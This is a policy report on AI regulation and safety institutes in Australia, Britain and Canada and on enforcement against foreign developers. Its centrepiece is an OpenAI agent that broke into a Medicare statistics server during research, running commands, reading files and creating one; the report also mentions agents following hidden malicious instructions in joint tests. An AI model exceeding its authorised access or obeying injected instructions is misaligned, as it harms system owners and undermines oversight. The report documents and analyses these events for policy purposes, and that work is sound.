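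## What happened in Australia, Britain and Canada, which set up institutes before binding rules?

Australia, Britain and Canada each set up a national AI safety institute before having a general law that bound AI developers, and none has passed one since. All three governments had promised or proposed such a law. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and British ministers have promised theirs several times without publishing it. Australia dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025. It announced a different plan eleven months later, after an AI agent broke into a government website.

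### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Organisations would have had to:

1. make someone accountable for AI and publish how the organisation would comply;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and control the quality and origin of their data;
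4. test AI before use and monitor it afterwards;
5. keep it under meaningful human oversight;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or produces what they see;
7. let people challenge the outcome;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. carry out a conformity assessment.

None of the ten required companies to tell the government when something went wrong. Husic left open whether to amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law for other laws to build on, or write a single AI act. On the same day, the government published a nearly identical voluntary standard so that companies could start early.

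A Senate inquiry recommended dedicated legislation that November. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, disagreed. In August 2025 it estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and advised ministers to pause the guardrails until they had checked where existing law fell short. If discrimination law already forbids a biased hiring tool, a second duty may add costs without protecting applicants any further. But a rejected applicant can use discrimination law only if she knows that software ranked her and can get evidence of how it did so. The guardrails on notice, challenges and records would have helped her do both.

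Husic lost his ministerial post after the May 2025 election but kept arguing for an AI act. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 largely followed the commission's advice. It relied on existing laws and regulators. The new A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute would advise those regulators but not enforce anything. In April 2026, 17 months after the Senate inquiry reported, the Australian Government (2026) replied that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

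The existing-law approach did produce some new duties. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely (2026) points out in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that having a person review the program's output does not remove the duty. The duty resembles the guardrail on notice, although few job applicants read privacy policies.

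### A change of direction in July 2026

The Australian government had begun to favour binding rules before it knew of any breach. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards for large data centres, which would have to put as much power into the grid as they use. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's briefing *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), he also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate policy.

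*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) attributes Australia's more interventionist approach to fears about national security and the speed of the technology. A consultation paper in September proposed safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. The proposals mainly covered what companies build in Australia, but the agent that caused the trouble belonged to an American company.

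### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI agent was researching how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI was using the agent for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products.

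The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agent found a way to run commands on the site's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

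The direct harm from the Medicare breach was minor. The data was aggregated and is now public, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

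The report was slow to reach the government and then spread slowly within it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. At 2.42am on 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

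| Stage | Australian dates, 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's record until its email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email until the prime minister's office and the institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have removed about 26 of the 92 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, because the company had not yet noticed anything to report. To shorten that stage, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

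Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to give partial information early. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents of this kind, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A developer with less money, or less reason to look, might find and report far fewer incidents.

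OpenAI apologised in late September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

### What failed, and what the law did not reach

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried out its rapid review with the cyber security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. It found that officials treated the email as a technical flaw to fix and were slow to consider what it meant for policy, because the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks. The department called for faster information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and for fewer old and internet-facing systems.

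Some of this was foreseeable, because an earlier audit, covered in Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, had found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". Defence minister Richard Marles said the rapid review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". That may be true of the specialist agencies, but they learned of the breach only when Services Australia told them.

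Existing law had gaps in at least two places. Australia's reporting duties generally fall on the organisation that suffers an attack or loses personal data, so OpenAI had no clear duty to tell anyone what its agent had done to someone else's server.

Criminal law is also hard to apply to an autonomous agent. The basic offence of unauthorised access under Australia's Criminal Code requires someone to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it authorised neither the method nor the result. Prosecutors can sometimes attribute intent to a company through its managers or corporate culture, but that would be difficult if no manager knew what the agent was doing. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported in November that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

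### Eighteen recommendations and six duties

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. They cover four subjects.

The government should exchange information and staff with frontier companies and work with OpenAI's task force. To gain leverage, it should encourage companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia.

The government should consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported by a set deadline, including cases of misaligned behaviour, where an AI does something its developer did not intend. To encourage early reports of incidents and near misses, it should explore protections like Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials can do with information that companies share about a cyber incident. It should also consider new criminal offences.

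Agencies that lead national crisis plans should work out by the end of 2026 how AI could change the hazards they cover. The AI Safety Institute should consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation.

Government agencies should train staff in AI, improve their basic security and connect fewer systems to the internet. The Australian government had already ordered departments in September to urgently review outdated computers, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

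The recommendations on regulation mostly ask ministers to "consider" or "explore", so accepting them committed the government to very little. Albanese went further the same day by announcing six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
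- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

These duties apply to far fewer companies than the ten guardrails would have. A bank that builds a small model to assess loans would have had duties under the 2024 proposal, if lending counted as high-risk, but has none under this one. But the new plan adds incident reporting, which the old one lacked, and covers development as well as sale. Companies would have to report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News. If the final law keeps that wording and sets no threshold for harm, it would cover the Medicare breach, which caused none of the injuries that California's SB 53 generally requires. It could also lead to a great many reports. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June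 incident would have broken the proposed law.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry in October that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. Reporting is probably one of the easiest of the six duties to meet, so their support is weak evidence of how they would respond to the others.

### The regulator and the proposed offence

The Australian government has not said how large the planned regulator's penalties would be and has published no estimate of compliance costs, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

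Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia would therefore make testing compulsory but keep it separate from enforcement. The institute's small budget would make this difficult. If a thorough assessment cost A$700,000, ten would use up nearly a year's funding. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for the people to do this work.

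The possible criminal offence, "failure to prevent", would apply when an AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company without adequate procedures to prevent bribery can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, even if no manager knew. An AI version would avoid the need to prove intent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

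A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, and the institute's tests and guidance could help. "Harmful conduct" would also need a definition, because the agent in the Medicare case clearly did something wrong but did almost no damage. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because it is almost impossible to fine such rich companies enough. The proposed offence would punish the company, presumably with a fine, so it may not address his concern.

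### Does Australia need to host the training?

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wants Australia to "attract training compute" and sees its copyright licensing rules as the main obstacle. Australian law has no general exception for AI training, so developers may need licences for the works they copy. The government has so far sided with authors and artists.

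Her argument is persuasive for the September proposals. Safety conditions on frontier training have no effect if nobody trains a frontier model in the country. A government can inspect computers hosted in its country, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a data centre there cannot easily leave.

That argument is less persuasive for the six duties, which depend on access to Australian customers. A regulator could fine a company for concealing an incident wherever the company had trained its model. Hosting a data centre would give Australia more leverage, but attracting one might require concessions on copyright, energy or safety. Concessions on safety would remove some of the conditions that the data centre was meant to help Australia enforce.

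In its final report in November, Parliament's joint committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations, including on copyright payments and the safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The bill may therefore lead to a dispute over several industries' interests, as well as over how to test AI models.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain has relied on sector regulators since March 2023, when a Conservative government's white paper set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply these in their own fields, such as medicines, finance and data protection, but the paper gave them no new powers. Britain set up its institute eight months later, and it concentrated on frontier models, which no sector regulator covered.

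Before it won the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, mentioned such rules but did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would come within a year. By mid-2025 ministers were reportedly planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which would take longer. Press reports also linked the delay to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration.

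Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, twice introduced a bill to create an AI authority. The House of Lords passed the first version in 2024, but it lapsed at the general election. Bills from individual peers seldom become law without the government's support.

In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the present law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates them. If an employer's software flags a worker for dismissal, the Information Commissioner can examine how the employer used personal data, and the equality commission can look at discrimination. The worker may have a claim in an employment tribunal, but only if she learns that software was involved. None of these bodies can easily require changes from the company that built the software, and the committee says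 developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for a new AI bill and a single regulator with power to enforce it. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The British institute concentrates on security, so strengthening it would leave most of these problems unsolved.

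In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee instead started with frontier models and identified ten gaps in British law. These include the lack of powers to examine or stop a model, controls on models that companies use internally, enforceable containment during training, safety evidence before release, and whistleblower protection. The committee also argued that Britain will not gain the full economic benefit of AI unless people trust it, and listed incidents that had damaged trust, including one in which agents had "accessed government systems".

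Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes to secure them through the Manchester Compact, which he will seek while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Waiting has some advantages, since most frontier developers are foreign and would find shared rules harder to avoid. But Parliament often takes a year to pass a complex bill, and regulators then need time to apply it. If ministers wait for an agreement in late 2027, binding British rules are unlikely to take effect before 2029, the year by which Britain must hold its next general election.

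Britain could pass the least controversial parts now. Incident reporting and a right for the institute to test models would fit almost any international agreement, and ministers could add the rest later. Parliament has already acted quickly on narrow harms. A 2025 act, for example, made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent.

### Canada's lapsed act

Canada tried to legislate before it had an institute. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a bill that would also have reformed privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or bias, monitor the results, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the minister if it caused or was likely to cause serious harm. For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely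 to cause serious injury, a company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so legislators could not tell whom it would cover. Critics also objected that the AI commissioner enforcing the law would sit inside the industry ministry, which was trying to promote the companies being regulated. In late 2023 the government proposed long amendments to add general-purpose systems and a list of high-impact uses. A parliamentary committee was still working on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, causing all unfinished government bills to lapse.

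In September 2023 the Canadian government introduced a voluntary code for generative AI to cover the period until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) took effect. The C$50 million Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, but AIDA lapsed eight weeks later without taking effect. The institute supports research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs much of Canada's national AI programme.

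Mark Carney's government, elected in April 2025, put more emphasis on growth. In June, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and that he did not plan to revive AIDA in its old form. He prioritised privacy law, Canadian computing capacity and wider use of AI. Federal departments must follow binding rules when they automate decisions, and Quebec requires organisations to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated. Parliament has not replaced AIDA's duties for private developers.

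### Did the institutes delay legislation or prepare it?

The dates show that governments did not simply create institutes to avoid passing laws. AIDA had been in difficulty for more than two years when Canada's institute opened, and an unrelated political crisis later ended the bill. In Britain the institute came first, but the Labour government that promised a bill also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Relations with Washington and the dispute over copyright explain the British bill's delay at least as well as a wish to use the institute in place of a law.

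An institute can still make delay easier to defend. The Australian government announced its institute one week before it dropped the guardrails, and cited the institute as part of its approach in its April 2026 reply to the Senate. British ministers can point to the best-funded body of its kind when MPs ask what they are doing about frontier AI. Neither government has shown that it would have legislated sooner without an institute.

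There is some evidence that an institute also helps a country prepare for a law. Australia can plan compulsory evaluations because it already has a team that tests models, and the institute helped conduct the rapid review. British MPs can propose a legal right of access knowing that someone is competent to use it. But an institute may contribute little in an emergency if the law gives it no role, as the Medicare case shows. Australia's institute learned of the breach nine days after the company's email, at the same time as the prime minister's office.

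### Did incidents or evidence move governments?

In Australia, the Senate inquiry recommended a law and the Productivity Commission recommended a pause, and ministers took 15 months to decide against the guardrails. After OpenAI's email, they took only 61 days to announce the six duties and a regulator, even though the breach exposed no personal data. They moved faster partly because the victim was the government itself and OpenAI had waited so long to report the breach.

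The breach was only one of the causes. Albanese had already changed direction in July, and his officials had proposals on incident reporting for frontier training. The main change after the breach widened the scope from what companies build in Australia to every frontier company that operates there.

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier because of violent content, but had not told the police. Ministers summoned the company, which promised to refer more such cases. The Canadian government's first response was thus to obtain voluntary promises, even though the attack was far worse than a breach of a statistics website. The cases differ in many ways, including how much blame the developer deserved. But Australia had a current proposal that its officials could widen within weeks, while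 Canada had none because AIDA had lapsed a year earlier.

Britain has had committee reports, a well-funded institute and other countries' incidents to learn from, but its government has still decided to wait on binding rules. Australia may also take longer than its announcement suggests. Husic's proposed guardrails had ten detailed headings, three legislative options and his support as minister, but they were dropped after a change of minister and an unfavourable economic report. The government has not published a bill for the six duties, and the companies and industries they affect will have months to lobby before Parliament votes.

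## What can a country do about models built abroad?

Like Australia, most countries with an AI safety institute have no leading frontier developer of their own.

A country can generally regulate a foreign company that sells to its residents or harms them. The AI Act, for instance, applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. But officials cannot search an office or seize money in another country without that country's consent. Enforcing a law against a foreign developer therefore depends mostly on what the company has, or wants, in the country that passed it.

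### Sources of leverage

A country's most obvious tool is control over access to its customers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Italy is a medium-sized market, but OpenAI had reason to fear that other European regulators would follow.

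The same authority had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek answered its questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The app disappeared from Italian app stores and the authority ordered a block, but DeepSeek had already published its models' weights, so anyone in Italy could still download and run them. South Korea had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025, appointed a local representative, and resumed them in April after changing its privacy terms.

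A law can also apply because of who is harmed, even if the company sells nothing locally. OpenAI was not selling the agent that entered the Medicare site, so a duty limited to products on the Australian market would not have covered it. But a company with no local business has little to lose by ignoring the law.

A country can require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, so that the regulator has someone to contact. The AI Act requires this of developers of general-purpose models from outside the EU. The representative keeps the model's documentation and responds to the AI Office. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the office why. The representative may be a small service company with no access to the model and few assets, so appointing one does little to ensure that anyone pays a fine.

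Conditions on data centres affect developers that want land, electricity or chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. In a further step, countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips.

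Belfield points out that one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, far fewer than make most nuclear equipment. But those companies are in a few countries, so the import rule would mainly give leverage to the United States and its chipmaking allies. Kenya or Canada could set conditions only for data centres on its own territory. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge concentrations of computing power.

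Finally, a government can ask for cooperation, as Australia has done in its memorandums with frontier developers. A company faces no legal penalty for refusing, so the institute needs something to offer, such as secure testing or knowledge of local languages.

| Source of leverage | If the company refuses | If it leaves the market | If anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Fine or block | Residents lose the product; the threat is spent | Regulator can act against local hosts and sellers, but not recall copies |
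| Duties based on local harm | Fine or damages, if assets are within reach | Duty still covers harm the company causes | Developer may blame whoever altered or ran the model |
| Local representative | Separate breach that can justify a fine | Regulator loses its contact | EU exempts open-source models without systemic risk |
| Data-centre conditions | No permit or power connection | Company can move future work, but not the building | Conditions can cover large hosts, but not private computers |
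| Cooperation agreement | No penalty | Cooperation can continue | Institute can test the model without an agreement |

### When companies hold products back

A company can also pressure a government by threatening to leave. In August 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year under the same law. News mattered less to Meta's business than to Google's search business. A government can expect AI developers to make a similar comparison between the cost of complying and the business they would lose by leaving.

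Meta has also withheld AI models from Europe. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that process images. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those versions, so the licence restricted European developers more than consumers.

Complete withdrawal seems unusual, since most of the releases GovAI counted reached the EU without delay. A small country has less reason to expect the same, because a developer gives up much less revenue by avoiding it.

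### Serving notice, collecting fines and getting evidence

A regulator that orders a foreign developer with no local office to hand over its test records and pay a fine first has to deliver the order. The Hague Service Convention of 1965 lets one government ask another to deliver legal documents, but it covers civil and commercial cases, so a regulator's order may fall outside it. Delivering the order is the problem that a local representative solves best.

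Fines against foreign companies are harder to collect. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties totaling about €95 million on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. Clearview had no office in the EU, denied that European law applied to it, and had reportedly paid nothing by late 2025. American and English courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

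Clearview is close to the worst case for enforcement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have European subsidiaries and customers, so a European authority has assets to pursue. Compensation is also easier to enforce abroad than fines are. Many American states enforce a foreign court's award of damages if the court had jurisdiction and the trial was fair, so a country where a developer has no assets to seize still has a reason to include liability in its law.

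A third difficulty is getting evidence, because the records of a training run or an escaped agent are usually on the developer's computers. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their investigators request data directly from American communications and cloud companies, but these agreements are for serious crime. Australia's covers offences with a maximum prison sentence of at least three years, so it would not help a regulator with a routine inspection. A law can get round the problem by treating a model as unsafe if its developer withholds the test results, a presumption borrowed from the EU's product liability rules.

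The developer's own government can also hinder testing by other countries' institutes. The American export order against Anthropic, for example, appears to have covered a foreign institute's testers too.

### American trade pressure

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. The next day President Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. He predicted a "substantial" tariff and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A few days earlier, members of Congress had asked for such an investigation and wanted it to cover the Digital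 Services Act as well, which deals with illegal content and other online harms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

A trade consultant told 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, that tariffs of this kind hurt exporters who have nothing to do with technology. The article also notes that in June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne over France's digital services tax. He has made a similar threat against EU countries that plan new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

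Suppose a country exports $20 billion of goods a year to the United States and is considering a $10 million fine on an American developer. If the United States responded with a 5% tariff on those goods, it would cost $1 billion a year. If ministers see a 1% chance of that tariff, its expected cost in the first year equals the fine.

American trade pressure has worked at least once. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU, a much larger market, has continued to fine American companies. These disputes were about tax and competition, not AI safety. But the American institute's official duties include opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, so AI rules are a plausible next target. Smaller countries may gain some protection by acting together, although the tariffs the White House announced on 23 July over goods made with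 forced labour covered more than 60 countries at once.

### What the joint tests found

Countries can also pool their technical capacity. The institutes' international network has published three joint tests. The tests were meant mainly to compare methods, so the scores are weak evidence of how safe any particular product is.

| Test | Led by | What the institutes tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
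| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on school maths, reading and multilingual questions | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages | Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | Singapore; Britain for cybersecurity | AI agents on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and on hacking tasks | Agents were less safe than chatbots in the earlier test |

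The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that in the first test, Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9% on school maths, while the American institute scored it at 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning and had extracted its answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On the reading test, the three teams deliberately wrote different instructions and got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. If a law set a danger level at 80 on a test like this, the same model would exceed it when tested by the American institute but not when tested by the British or Singaporean one.

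The second test used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English, and that protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions, which an English-only test would have missed.

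In the third test, an agent passed if, for example, it refused to commit fraud or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40% in English. In their best languages, one agent reached about 57% and the other about 35%. Some failures were not dangerous. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 23% to 28% of cases and were usually more lenient, so institutes still need people who speak each language.

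The United States did not take part in the network's third joint test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint test in the published record, so the network's public results are well behind the agents that companies now use.

### Accepting another country's test

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts a test that another has run. If ten institutes each spent $500,000 on a full assessment of the same model, they would spend $5 million in total. If one of them ran a common set of tests for $400,000, and each of the ten spent $100,000 testing the model in local languages and with local systems, such as a national benefits service, the total would be $1.4 million, a saving that would matter most to the smallest institutes.

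Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if those laboratories follow agreed methods and inspectors monitor their work. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical. An agreement on AI could work the same way, which would let countries share evidence even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

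The institutes would first have to agree on a test method in enough detail to avoid the discrepancies of 2024. They would also need to specify which version of a model a result covers and which changes require a new test, since a model, unlike a chemical, can change after the test. Someone would have to check that each institute is competent. The developer's agreement with the testing institute would also have to let the institute share results, including details that could help an attacker, with partners who can keep them secret.

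The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took a first step in July 2026 with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives outside evaluators common advice on choosing, running and debugging automated tests. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person, which are the tests a government would most want to rely on. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's members will work on further guidance, especially on agents.

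### Kenya's role and an African institute

Pooling can leave small institutes dependent on large ones. Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote ten tasks for the third test on fraud such as phishing and impersonation, and checked the results in Kiswahili. Singapore ran those tasks and designed the scoring. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run a model in any of the three tests. The same was true of Canada, so a lack of money does not fully explain it, and either country may have preferred its role. But an institute that cannot run a test cannot repeat it when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and a part of the test to lead.

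A shared African body could help. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed an African AI Safety Institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum. It found that only 26.8% of the African states it measured had taken concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The continental institute is still a proposal. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but, on the public record, no computers of its own for testing. Buying computing time for Kenya's institute might be a quicker start than founding a new organisation.

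### The Manchester Compact and the US-China channel

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree next year. People should be able to detect when AI goes wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public while staying out of criminals' hands. He also offered to share the British institute's expertise with other countries, which could help those that cannot test frontier models themselves.

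The compact is still a plan. Britain's institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. On the day of Burnham's announcement, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The standards may therefore have to require checks that nobody yet knows how to do well.

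*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker". The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so the United States or China could weaken the text or ignore it later. Even a weak agreement on incident reporting would help a country in Australia's position, especially if it required the developer to tell the affected country as well as its own government.

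The United States and China have begun separate talks. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed they needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. To be useful, the channel needs an agreed definition of an incident and officials on both sides who can answer at any hour. It connects only two governments, so a third country attacked by an American or Chinese AI agent would get a warning only if one of them passed it on.
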